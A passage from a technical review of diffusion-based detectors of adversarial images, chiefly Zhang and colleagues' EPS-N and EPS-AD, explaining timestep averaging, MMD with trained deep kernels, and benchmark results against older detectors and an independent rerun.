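On CIFAR-10, averaging the score over timesteps up to a last timestep T gives an AUROC above 0.96 for any T from 20 to 1,000, while the AUROC of a single score falls from 0.9768 at timestep 20 to near chance at 1,000. Averaging raises the best AUROC only from 0.9885 to 0.9916. Its main benefit to a defender is protection against a bad choice of timestep, at least if T is not too small.

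On ImageNet, EPS-N levels off near 0.82 for this attack, below the 0.8830 that a single score reaches at its best timestep. But with Zhang and colleagues' settings, EPS-N beat the single score on each of the other eleven attacks they tried on ImageNet at this budget.

Zhang and colleagues chose the values of T that performed best in these tests, 20 and 50, so they tuned T on one of the attacks they later used for evaluation. The flat curve on CIFAR-10 suggests that the tuning made little difference on that dataset. Sun and colleagues also use 20 when they set the purification noise with the EPS. They list using the same maximum for every image as a limitation, because the best value may differ from image to image.

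### Why short averages rank images the wrong way round

At T = 1 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is far below 0.5 because the adversarial image has the shorter EPS in about 77% of pairs. Reversing the decision rule would raise the AUROC to 0.7654, but the reversed rule would fail at T = 5, where adversarial images usually have the longer EPS.

At T = 1, the EPS is a single score at timestep 1. Without added noise, that score has an AUROC of 0.9508, so the noise seems to reverse the ranking.

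A possible explanation is that the score model processes the perturbation as texture. At timestep 1 it is trained on noise of only about one step out of 255, so it may treat a perturbation of four steps as part of the photograph, such as sand or fabric. Weak noise is harder to detect on sand than on a clear sky, so the model predicts less noise and the score becomes shorter.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Take a perfectly smooth patch of sky, on which the model identifies the added noise exactly, so that each entry of the score is −z/σ_t. After an attack that moves each value by 0.031, suppose the model treats the perturbation as texture of variance 0.031², or about 0.00098. Each entry of the score then becomes

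−(perturbation + σ_t z) / (0.00098 + σ_t²)

With new noise at each timestep, the average squared entry of the EPS is as follows.

| Last timestep T | Smooth patch | The same patch after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 920 |
| 5 | 830 | 590 |
| 10 | 250 | 370 |
| 20 | 69 | 170 |

At T = 1, the attacked patch has a much shorter EPS than the smooth patch. As T grows, the random part of the EPS averages out. The smooth patch's EPS is entirely random, so it shrinks toward zero. The attacked patch keeps the part caused by the perturbation, so it has the longer EPS by T = 10. The measured AUROC crosses 0.5 between T = 2 and T = 5 on CIFAR-10 and between T = 5 and T = 10 on ImageNet.

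Without added noise, the same calculation gives a score of zero for the smooth patch and a score with a large norm for the attacked patch, which fits the high AUROC of the single score on CIFAR-10. If the detector reused its noise, the ranking would still be reversed at T = 20, so the measured values suggest that Zhang and colleagues drew new noise at each timestep, although their pseudocode does not specify this. Real photographs contain both smooth and textured areas, so the calculation can explain the reversal but cannot predict exact AUROC values.

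### Why a long average is stable

At most timesteps up to 1,000, the noised image contains hardly any trace of the perturbation. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) describes this effect in an attack that uses a score model to help shape the perturbation. At large timesteps, the score-based part of the attack's objective did not change during optimisation because the added noise overwhelmed the perturbation. Small timesteps also worked better in *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026), a study of detecting generated faces, though detectors there look for traces of an image generator.

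The 20 useful scores still have a large effect on an average that includes 980 nearly useless ones, because the early scores are much longer. In the example with narrow directions, the first 20 timesteps supply about 83% of the weight that an average over 1,000 timesteps gives to a deviation in a narrow direction. Dividing by 1,000 instead of 20 shortens the EPS of natural and adversarial images alike, so it does not change the AUROC, which depends only on their order.

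The late scores weaken detection slightly because they add ordinary differences between scenes that are unrelated to an attack. In the example, the attack multiplies the squared length of the EPS by about 8 at T = 20 and by about 7 at T = 1,000. The measured AUROC on CIFAR-10 also declines slowly, from 0.9916 to 0.9671. A single score at a late timestep fails where the average still works, because the average also includes the early scores.

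### Leaving out the added noise

The published code has a separate setting for the added noise, so one can average the scores over the same timesteps while giving the model the unaltered image each time. Zhang and colleagues compared the versions with and without added noise on ImageNet, using twelve attacks at a budget of only 1/255. They used the full detector, EPS-AD, rather than EPS-N. EPS-AD compares the EPS of a test image with those of natural images.

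Adding noise improved the AUROC for every attack, by 1.86 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 4.84 points, from 0.9443 to 0.9927, for the Euclidean version of BIM. The gain for ordinary FGSM was only 0.28 points because the detector already reached 0.9954 without noise. On average, the share of clean-adversarial image pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by more than half, from 3.4% to 1.6%.

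Zhang and colleagues take this as agreement with Theorem 1. But in the theorem's Gaussian case, added noise should make detection slightly harder, because it introduces randomness and the factor γ_t shrinks the perturbation. The gain more likely arises because the score model was trained on noised images and gives more reliable scores for them. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether they retrained the deep kernel, the trained similarity function inside EPS-AD, for the version without noise. If they did not, that version used a kernel fitted to a different kind of input, and part of the gain may come from the mismatch.

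## Comparing a test image with natural reference images

Taking the length of an EPS reduces its 3,072 numbers to one and discards its direction. If an EPS had only two entries, (4, 3) and (5, 0) would both have length 5, and EPS-N would treat them alike even if natural images often produced the first and almost never the second. Zhang and colleagues' full detector, EPS-AD, also uses the direction. It compares the whole EPS of a test image with the EPSs of a set of natural images and rejects the image if its EPS is too different from theirs.

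The direction of the EPS should contain information about an attack. An adversarial perturbation shifts the EPS in the opposite direction to itself, so the EPS of an adversarial image includes a faint, sign-reversed copy of the perturbation. A natural photograph of gravel and an attacked photograph of the sky might have EPSs of the same length, but their directions would differ.

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

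A kernel is a function that takes two vectors and returns a number for how similar they are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²))

where ‖a − b‖ is the Euclidean distance between the vectors. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, two vectors σ apart have 0.61, and two vectors 3σ apart have only 0.01.

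The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses a kernel to measure how far apart two groups are:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the total is zero. Otherwise, members tend to resemble their own group more than the other, and the total is positive. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) explains that some kernels, including the Gaussian, give an MMD of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

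The usual way to estimate the MMD from samples, given for example in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out the similarity of each item to itself. For a second group of m items, that means dividing by m(m − 1), which is zero for a single test image. EPS-AD therefore uses a version that includes the self-comparisons. For natural images x₁ to xₙ and one test image y, it computes

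MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The first term involves only the natural images, so it is the same for every test image. With a Gaussian kernel, the last term is always 1. The ranking of test images therefore depends only on the middle term, the cross-term, which is twice the average similarity between the test image's EPS and those of the natural images. EPS-AD flags test images when this average is low.

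Such an average is a kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. So the detector estimates a density, as PixelDefend does, but of EPSs instead of images.

### An example with three reference vectors

Suppose three natural images have the EPSs (3, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), and the bandwidth is 1. The two test vectors are the ones that EPS-N could not distinguish.

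| Reference EPS | Similarity to (4, 3) | Similarity to (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| (4, 2) | 0.607 | 0.082 |
| (3, 3) | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.432 | 0.055 |

The average similarity among the reference vectors, counting each one's similarity to itself, is 0.527. The squared MMD is therefore 0.527 − 2 × 0.432 + 1 = 0.66 for (4, 3) and 0.527 − 2 × 0.055 + 1 = 1.42 for (5, 0). The detector ranks (5, 0) as more suspicious than (4, 3), although both vectors have length 5.

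Even the vector that fits in well has an MMD² far from zero, because a single point cannot reproduce the spread of a group. The value is useful only for comparing test images with one another or with a threshold.

### Where a Gaussian kernel falls short

Zhang and colleagues add a corollary to their theorem about Gaussian images. Under the same assumptions, the similarity measured by a Gaussian kernel is more likely to be high between two natural EPSs than between a natural and an adversarial one. The corollary is correct, but it doesn't give the size of the difference, and in this case the direction of the EPS is useless.

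The theorem assumes that natural EPSs are spread evenly in all directions around zero. If each entry has standard deviation s, the average similarity of a test image to a very large number of natural ones is

constant × exp(−‖S(y)‖² / (2(σ² + s²)))

This formula depends on the test image only through the length of its EPS. With enough reference images, the comparison would rank images exactly as EPS-N does, and the AUROC for the example in the previous section would again be 0.54. The direction of the EPS can help only if natural EPSs point in some directions more often than others, as the three reference vectors do.

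A Gaussian kernel also gives every entry of the EPS the same weight and uses the same bandwidth everywhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of points, each forming nine clusters. The clusters have the same centres in both sets, but they are round in the first and stretched in different ways in the second. No single bandwidth suits all nine clusters, so a Gaussian kernel needs many points to detect the difference, and Liu and colleagues train the kernel to solve this.

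### The deep kernel

A deep kernel contains a neural network φ that turns each vector into a shorter list of features. EPS-AD uses the form that Liu and colleagues proposed:

k(a, b) = [(1 − ε₀) κ(φ(a), φ(b)) + ε₀] q(a, b)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features and q is a Gaussian kernel on the EPSs themselves. The constant ε₀ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the attacker's budget. For φ, Zhang and colleagues adapted the discriminator of DCGAN, a small convolutional network designed to separate real images from generated ones. In their published settings, the adapted network outputs 300 features.

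Suppose that ε₀ = 0.1 and that a reference EPS has the same plain similarity, q = 0.8, to the EPSs of a natural and an adversarial test image. If the network's features give κ = 0.9 for the natural image and 0.05 for the adversarial one, the deep kernel gives

- natural: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.73
- adversarial: (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.12

The network thus separates two images that are equally similar to the reference under the plain Gaussian kernel. The ε₀ term is a safeguard in case the network maps two different vectors to the same features, since q could still distinguish them when κ could not.

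When a vector is compared with itself, κ and q are both 1, so the deep kernel is also 1. The last term of the MMD formula is still constant, and the cross-term alone determines the ranking here too.

### Training the kernel on attacked images

To train the kernel, Zhang and colleagues compute the EPSs of 10,000 natural images, 10,000 images attacked with FGSM and 10,000 attacked with its Euclidean version, FGSM-ℓ2, all at a budget of 1/255. They then adjust the network, both bandwidths and ε₀ to maximise

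J = MMD² / (standard deviation of the MMD² estimate)

where the MMD is between natural and attacked images, and the standard deviation is scaled so that it doesn't depend on the sample size. Without the division, training could increase the MMD simply by multiplying the kernel by a large number, which would not improve detection.

Sutherland and colleagues proposed J in 2017 for tests that compare two large groups, and Liu and colleagues later proved that, with enough data, maximising it selects the best of the candidate kernels. EPS-AD has to classify one image at a time, but J is still a sensible target because a high J also means good separation of single images. An image's margin here means its average similarity to natural images minus its average similarity to attacked ones. MMD² is then the average amount by which a natural image's margin exceeds an attacked image's margin, and the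 denominator of J is twice the standard deviation of that difference. If the difference follows a Gaussian, J = 1 means that the natural image has the larger margin in 97.7% of pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.977. This result does not apply exactly to EPS-AD, which leaves out the similarity to attacked images once training is over.

Training on a budget of only 1/255 is probably a good choice, because a detector that can find weak perturbations usually finds strong ones too, while the reverse is less certain. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025) tests this with a different detector on CIFAR-10. After training on FGSM at 2/255, that detector had an AUROC of 0.9944 against PGD at 4/255. With the two budgets swapped, the AUROC was 0.9554.

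EPS-AD is partly supervised because training its kernel uses attacked images, although training its score model does not. Zhang and colleagues say that diffusion-based detectors do well on unfamiliar attacks because they model natural images directly. That is true of S-N and EPS-N, which need no attacked images, but only partly true of EPS-AD. Liu and colleagues show that training a kernel is close to training an ordinary classifier. The amount by which a classifier's accuracy at separating two groups exceeds 50% equals an MMD with a particular simple kernel.

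The kernel was not trained on ten of the twelve attacks in the main experiments, but most of those ten follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, as FGSM does. A kernel that has learned to recognise the patterns gradient-based attacks produce may do worse on an attack that produces different ones.

The same type of kernel can work without a diffusion model. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) applies one to the images themselves, using features from the second-to-last layer of the classifier being protected. This ties the kernel to one classifier, whereas EPS-AD does not use the classifier when it checks an image.

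### What a user has to supply

To run EPS-AD on a new kind of image, a user needs the following:

- a score model that suits the images, either pretrained or trained for the purpose
- a set of natural reference images, of which Zhang and colleagues use 500
- natural and attacked images for training the kernel, which also requires a classifier to attack
- a threshold on the MMD

Zhang and colleagues released trained kernels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the third item matters mostly for other data. For training the CIFAR-10 kernel, the paper gives a learning rate of 0.00002, but the published command uses 0.002.

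The reference set should not include any test images, because a test image compared with itself has a similarity of 1, which would raise its average by up to 1/500. It is unclear how many reference images are necessary. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with sets of 100 to 500 images, but these seem to be the images tested rather than the reference images, because they varied the set size in the same way for S-N, which uses no reference images. The results for EPS-AD barely changed, with an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.9990 for 100 images and 0.9994 for 500.

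The method does not come with a threshold, since AUROC does not require one. Zhou and colleagues list EPS-AD among the detectors that classify images one by one without explicitly controlling false alarms. A user could control them with the p-value from PixelDefend, by counting how many reference images are no more similar to the rest of the set than the test image is. With 500 reference images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.2%. This would work only if later natural images resemble the reference images and the kernel was not trained on those reference images.

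### Separating the contributions of the EPS and the kernel

The deep kernel is itself a trained network, so it might detect attacks without the score. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by giving the kernel raw pixels instead of EPSs. Across the twelve attacks, the AUROC was between 0.7066 and 0.7133 at a budget of 2/255 and between 0.7101 and 0.7176 at 4/255. With EPSs, it was at least 0.9983 in every case.

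The EPS is therefore essential to the method, but the raw-pixel results are odd. The type of attack made almost no difference, and doubling the perturbation budget raised the average AUROC only from 0.711 to 0.714, so whatever the raw-pixel version detects hardly depends on the size of the perturbation. As with the test without added noise, it is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues retrained the kernel, and a mismatched kernel would exaggerate the contribution of the EPS.

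The difference between EPS-N and EPS-AD shows what the kernel contributes. Against FGSM-ℓ2 at 4/255 on ImageNet, EPS-N, which uses only the length of the EPS, has an AUROC of 0.8191, and EPS-AD has an AUROC of 1.0000. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the direction of the EPS, which the length discards. But EPS-AD also learns from 20,000 attacked images, unlike EPS-N. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of EPS-AD with a plain Gaussian kernel, which would show how much of the gain comes from direction alone.

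### Results for different last timesteps

Zhang and colleagues repeated the timestep experiment with EPS-AD, again using FGSM-ℓ2 at a budget of 4/255. They had trained the kernel with the same type of attack at a lower budget.

| Last timestep T | EPS-AD, CIFAR-10 | EPS-AD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5166 | 0.5112 |
| 2 | 0.5368 | 0.5545 |
| 5 | 0.6994 | 0.5662 |
| 10 | 0.9566 | 0.6912 |
| 20 | 0.9994 | 0.9917 |
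| 50 | 0.9988 | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 0.9985 | 0.9930 |
| 200 | 0.9943 | – |
| 500 | 0.9910 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.9870 | – |

Like EPS-N, the full detector fails when T is too small and performs only slightly worse when T is too large. On CIFAR-10, it is worse than the length alone at T = 5, where the length reaches 0.8018, and the two are about equal at T = 10. At T = 20, the full detector puts 0.06% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.84% for the length. On ImageNet, the full detector's advantage over the length appears abruptly between T = 10 and T = 20.

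The kernel, as well as the EPS, may contribute to the poor results at small T. The published commands train the kernel on EPSs with T = 20 for CIFAR-10 and T = 50 for ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention training a separate kernel for each row of the table. An EPS with a small T is much longer. For the smooth patch of sky in the previous section, it is about 3.5 times as long at T = 5 as at T = 20, so squared distances between such EPSs are about 12 times as large. With a fixed bandwidth, a Gaussian similarity of 0.5 would drop to 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. Nearly all images would then have similarities close to 0 with all the reference images, which would make them hard to rank. An EPS that is too short causes less trouble, because all similarities move towards 1 but can keep their order.

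Anyone who changes T should therefore retrain the kernel, or at least check that it still works.

### Computing cost

Running the score model takes most of the time. One RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory takes 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image, so it could check about two million CIFAR-10 images or about 36,000 ImageNet images a day. The time grows almost in proportion to T, by about 1.5 milliseconds per timestep on CIFAR-10 and 47 milliseconds on ImageNet.

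On CIFAR-10, the older detectors that Zhang and colleagues timed took 0.012 to 0.029 seconds per image, so EPS-AD is only somewhat slower. On ImageNet, those detectors took 0.020 to 0.069 seconds per image, which makes EPS-AD at least 34 times slower. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports an even larger gap on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where EPS-AD took 397 seconds for 100 images, or about 4 seconds each, while four other detectors took 1.8 to 4.9 seconds for all 100.

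Smaller inputs save much of this time. Zhang and colleagues also ran the ImageNet detector on images of 128 by 128 pixels.

| Last timestep T | AUROC, full size | Seconds per image | AUROC, 128 × 128 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6912 | 0.498 | 0.6385 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 0.9917 | 0.992 | 0.7501 | 0.335 |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 2.369 | 0.9991 | 0.780 |
| 100 | 0.9930 | 4.696 | 0.9392 | 1.519 |

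At T = 50, the smaller images cut the time by two thirds and barely lower the AUROC. They also make the AUROC much more sensitive to T, and it falls to 0.7501 at T = 20 and 0.9392 at T = 100. A user can instead save time by keeping full-size images and lowering T to 20, which takes about one second per image and still gives 0.9917. To save more time, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a diffusion model built for lower resolutions or averaging over every second timestep, but they tested neither.

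Preparing the detector also takes time, but only has to be done once. At the measured speeds, computing the EPSs of the 30,000 training images would take about 20 hours for ImageNet and 20 minutes for CIFAR-10. Computing those of the 500 reference images would take another 20 minutes for ImageNet, and the detector can store these reference EPSs and reuse them for every test image.

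## How well the detector works on the dataset its score model was trained on

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested S-N, EPS-N and EPS-AD on CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-10 score model, and on ImageNet photographs with an ImageNet score model. Each test used 500 natural images and 500 attacked images made from different originals. The attacks targeted two common convolutional networks, WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

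They ran twelve attacks at eight budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255. FGSM, BIM and PGD make up six of the twelve, because each has an ordinary and a Euclidean version. CW and AutoAttack are two more. The other four are less familiar:

- MM, the minimum-margin attack, is a faster relative of AutoAttack.
- MIM is BIM with momentum, so each step partly continues the previous ones.
- TIM looks for a perturbation that still works if the image shifts by a few pixels.
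- DI-MIM runs MIM on randomly varied copies of the image.

### The older detectors

Zhang and colleagues compared their detectors with four older ones. All four use the classifier's features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute from an image.

- KD, kernel density, estimates how closely natural training images surround the test image in the features of the last hidden layer.
- LID, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance from the test image.
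- MD, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the features lie from the average of a class, relative to how much they normally vary.
- LiBRe turns the classifier into a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible weights instead of fixed ones, and checks how much its output varies over that range. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on ImageNet.

KD, LID and MD feed their measurements to a logistic regression classifier, which learns from natural, noisy and attacked images. In the main comparison, they were trained on the same attack they were tested on. The kernel in EPS-AD was trained only on FGSM and FGSM-ℓ2 at 1/255, so the set-up favoured the older detectors, if anything.

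### Results at two budgets

The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve attacks, calculated from the published results, with the lowest value for any single attack in brackets. Of the older detectors, MD has the best average in all three columns.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-N | 0.9955 (0.9674) | 0.8738 (0.6762) | 0.5388 (0.5199) |
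| EPS-N | 0.9982 (0.9883) | 0.9422 (0.7172) | 0.6099 (0.5462) |
| EPS-AD | 0.9998 (0.9991) | 1.0000 (1.0000) | 0.9843 (0.9549) |
| MD | 0.9865 (0.9586) | 0.9429 (0.8612) | 0.8111 (0.7313) |

On CIFAR-10, even the length of a single score detects adversarial images almost perfectly at this budget, which leaves little room for more elaborate detectors to improve. The differences among the best detectors are too small to mean much. Against TIM, for example, MD reaches 0.9998 and EPS-AD 0.9993. Zhang and colleagues also compared EPS-AD with R-Rejection, which lets the classifier itself reject doubtful images. R-Rejection's results ranged from 0.7610 to 0.9420 across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, while EPS-AD reached at least 0.9991 on each.

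The detectors differ much more on ImageNet. At 4/255, S-N has a lower average than any of the four older detectors, and its results depend heavily on the attack, with an AUROC of 0.9828 against FGSM but only 0.7208 against BIM. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 4/255, whereas BIM's five small steps can partly cancel out. PGD differs from BIM only in its random starting point, yet S-N detects it much more easily, with an AUROC of 0.8974. This is probably because the random start adds noise to the image, which lengthens the score whether or not it helps the attack.

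At a budget of 1/255 on ImageNet, S-N gets between 0.52 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Averaging the scores raises this only to between 0.55 and 0.69. MD does considerably better than either, so diffusion-based detectors that use only length lose their advantage over the older methods at this budget. EPS-AD still gets between 0.9549 and 0.9997. Most of its success with weak attacks on ImageNet therefore comes from comparing whole EPS vectors with a trained kernel rather than from averaging.

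At 1/255, the weakest attack strength, EPS-AD detects PGD slightly less well than BIM (0.9637 against 0.9845), although PGD's random start adds noise. If EPS-AD only measured the amount of noise, PGD should be easier to detect, as it is for S-N and EPS-N. Its kernel may instead respond to patterns that the classifier's gradient leaves in the perturbation, which random noise would partly hide. But the Euclidean versions don't show the reversal (0.9961 for PGD and 0.9927 for BIM), so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

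The kernel was trained on two attacks, FGSM and FGSM-ℓ2, which have the two highest scores at 1/255 (0.9982 and 0.9997). The other ten attacks average 0.9813. Training on an attack therefore helps a little, but the kernel also works on attacks it was not trained on.

The AUROC varied little between runs. Over five random seeds at 4/255, its standard deviation was below 0.001 for every attack on both datasets except MM on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.003.

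### Unfamiliar attacks and other classifiers

To test the older detectors on unfamiliar attacks, Zhang and colleagues retrained KD, LID and MD on CIFAR-10 with only FGSM and FGSM-ℓ2. LID's AUROC fell by up to 0.034, while MD's fell by less than 0.01 on every attack and KD's hardly changed. These losses are smaller than one might expect from the paper's emphasis on unseen attacks. Most of the twelve attacks are gradient-based, so much of what a detector learns from one of them also applies to the others.

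A change of classifier made a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained the older detectors with ResNet-50 and then gave them ImageNet images that the attacker had crafted against ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family. The results for BIM at 4/255 are typical:

| Detector | Attack on ResNet-50 | Attack on ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.9797 | 0.5847 |
| LID | 0.9808 | 0.7663 |
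| MD | 0.9835 | 0.7684 |
| LiBRe | 0.9269 | 0.7161 |
| S-N | 0.7208 | 0.7166 |
| EPS-N | 0.9215 | 0.9178 |
| EPS-AD | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The results of the three diffusion-based detectors barely change because these detectors never use the classifier's features. But the comparison is partly unfair to the other detectors. An image crafted against ResNet-101 may fail to fool ResNet-50. If it does fail, its features in ResNet-50 may look fairly normal, and missing it does less harm. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of these images ResNet-50 mislabelled.

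Zhang and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included attacked images so that it would learn to label them correctly. At 4/255, MD fell to between 0.7489 and 0.8141 over ten attacks, while EPS-AD stayed between 0.9955 and 1.0000. They suggest that the attacks seldom deceive such a classifier, which makes the attacked images poor training examples for the older detectors. If so, EPS-AD also detects many failed attacks, rejecting images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. This is useful for finding out who is attacking a system, but it loses some correct answers.

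The ImageNet tests also included DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. EPS-AD scored at least 0.9993 on eleven attacks at 4/255 but 0.9606 on TIM. TIM was also the hardest attack for EPS-AD to detect on the adversarially trained classifier at 2/255 (0.9407) and the second hardest on ResNet-50 at 1/255 (0.9561). TIM in effect blurs the gradient before each step, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Such smooth patterns are among the broad directions in the earlier Gaussian example, along which a perturbation is hard to detect. An attacker might make perturbations even harder to detect by smoothing them further.

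### Whole numbers and fractions

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, but most attacks compute fractional values. A detector tested on unrounded attacked images and natural images may detect the fractions instead of the attack. Saving the attacked images as ordinary files would round the values and remove that clue. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the attacked images before testing.

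FGSM provides a partial check because it produces whole numbers anyway. It moves each value by exactly one step at a budget of 1/255, and by four at 4/255. EPS-AD reaches 0.9982 against FGSM on ImageNet at 1/255, higher than for most of the attacks that produce fractions, so it evidently doesn't need fractions to detect an attack.

Rounding could still change the results for the iterative attacks, especially at the lowest budget. With BIM at 1/255, each of the five steps moves a value up or down by 0.2, so the total change is 0.2, 0.6 or 1 in either direction. Rounding would turn 0.2 into 0 and 0.6 into 1, which alters the perturbation considerably and might also stop it from fooling the classifier. At 4/255 the possible changes are 0.8, 2.4 and 4, which round to 1, 2 and 4, so rounding would probably affect the high scores at this budget less.

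### An independent rerun

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, by a separate group of researchers, proposes a competing detector and also tests EPS-AD. They used ImageNet100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and created 1,000 attacked images per attack at a budget of 4/255. Their iterative attacks took ten steps instead of five.

On eight attacks that follow the classifier's gradient or search near its decision boundaries, EPS-AD scored between 0.9918 and 0.9998. These scores are slightly below the perfect ones Zhang and colleagues reported for ImageNet, but they support their main result. The evidence is fairly convincing because it comes from competitors, whose own detector scored between 0.9863 and 0.9944 and beat EPS-AD on only two of the eight attacks. The attackers in this test had access to the classifier but no information about the detector.

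The competing detector, Perturbation Forgery, uses no diffusion model when it checks an image. It is an ordinary neural network that learns to separate natural images from images with forged perturbations. The procedure for making these is as follows:

1. Attack some natural images with FGSM, subtract the originals, and fit a Gaussian distribution to the resulting perturbations.
2. For each batch of training images, randomly shift the mean and covariance of that distribution, so that the network meets many kinds of noise.
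3. Draw noise from the shifted distribution and keep it only in selected places, mostly near edges in the parts of the image that stand out or that matter to a classifier.
4. Add this noise to half the images in the batch and train the network to tell the two halves apart.

The third step prepares the network for attacks made with generative models. These attacks make strong changes in detailed areas of an image and weak ones in the background. The paper tests five of them. CDA, TTP and M3D use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is an image-producing network trained against a second network that is trained to recognise its output. Diff-Attack and Diff-PGD use a diffusion model to keep the attacked image realistic. The last column gives the results for Perturbation Forgery without the part of step 3 that restricts the noise to edges.

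| Attack | Generative model | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery | Without the edge restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | GAN | 0.9674 | 0.9878 | 0.9868 |
| TTP | GAN | 0.6997 | 0.9678 | 0.7235 |
| M3D | GAN | 0.7265 | 0.9364 | 0.6984 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion | 0.4700 | 0.9223 | 0.5231 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion | 0.1507 | 0.9223 | 0.5547 |

EPS-AD detects CDA well but TTP and M3D poorly, and it does slightly worse than guessing on Diff-Attack. On Diff-PGD, it ranks the natural image as more suspicious than the attacked one in about 85% of pairs.

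The last column helps explain some of this. Without the edge restriction, Perturbation Forgery trains on noise spread over larger areas, and its results on the three GAN attacks follow nearly the same pattern as those of EPS-AD. The EPS-AD kernel was also trained on widespread noise, from FGSM, which covers the whole image, so it may have learned to recognise changes everywhere and miss those confined to a few places. If so, training the kernel on localised perturbations might fix the problem without changing the score model.

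A detector that only missed the perturbation would score about 0.5, so the Diff-PGD result needs a further explanation. The score model may be partly responsible. Diff-PGD produces its final image with a diffusion model, and diffusion models tend to generate images to which they assign high probability. The image may have less camera grain and fewer compression artefacts than a real photograph, so another diffusion model may rate it as more typical. Similarly, Kozyra and Reinert's score-length detector ranked images from other datasets as slightly more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

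Reversing the decision rule would raise the AUROC on Diff-PGD to 0.8493, but the reversed rule would fail on almost every other attack. Rejecting images that are either too far from the references or unusually close to them might catch some of both kinds of attack, but it would also reject natural images at both extremes. Zhou and colleagues, who include Feng Liu from the original EPS-AD team, also describe EPS-AD as vulnerable to attacks based on diffusion models, although they did not rerun EPS-AD.

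The rerun also covers attacks on face recognition. EPS-AD scored 0.9647 against TIPIM, which makes small changes to a face image, and between 0.9260 and 0.9578 against adversarial stickers, glasses and masks. The last three are visible objects, quite unlike the faint perturbations the kernel was designed for. Perturbation Forgery did better on all four attacks, scoring at least 0.9885.

### Passing an image through the diffusion model and back

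In *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) use a diffusion model for detection without measuring scores directly. They convert images into noise and back, then train a classifier to recognise attacked images from their reconstructions.

The conversion uses DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that can work without random numbers. At each step towards noise, the model predicts the noise in the current image, and the method uses the prediction to calculate the image at the next noise level. The method then reverses these steps to recover the image. The recovered image differs slightly from the original because the steps are finite and the model's predictions are imperfect. Attacked images should come back with different errors from natural ones, because the diffusion model was trained only on natural images.

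For each attack, Lorenz and colleagues prepared 10,000 natural images and 10,000 successfully attacked ones. They trained a standard image classifier on 80% of these images and tested it on 10%, or 1,000 of each kind. On ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, the AUROC was 0.9930 for FGSM, 0.9909 for PGD and 0.9969 for AutoAttack. For CW, for which they state no budget, it was 0.9593.

These figures are in the same range as those for EPS-AD, but Lorenz and colleagues trained their detector on the attack they tested. When they trained it on five kinds of attack, it worked well on stronger versions of those attacks and very poorly on new kinds. They describe the method as an addition to other defences, not a complete defence. EPS-AD depends far less on knowing the attack in advance, at least for gradient-based attacks.

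The round trip is also long. Against PGD at 1/255, the share of images classified correctly depends strongly on the number of steps:

| Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 250 | 53.0% |
| 500 | 80.3% |
| 750 | 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 93.2% |
| 2,000 | 96.1% |

At 250 steps, the detector is barely better than chance and misclassifies 92% of natural images as adversarial. EPS-AD runs its score model only 20 to 50 times per image.

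Lorenz and colleagues report a perfect AUROC for DiffAttack, the diffusion-based attack on which EPS-AD scored 0.4700 in the independent rerun. This suggests that such attacks leave traces that a detector can learn from examples. But DiffAttack shrinks the image, and Lorenz and colleagues then added a blank border to restore the size their diffusion model needs. They do not say whether they also shrank and padded the natural images. If they did not, the classifier could have learned to recognise the border.

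### False alarms

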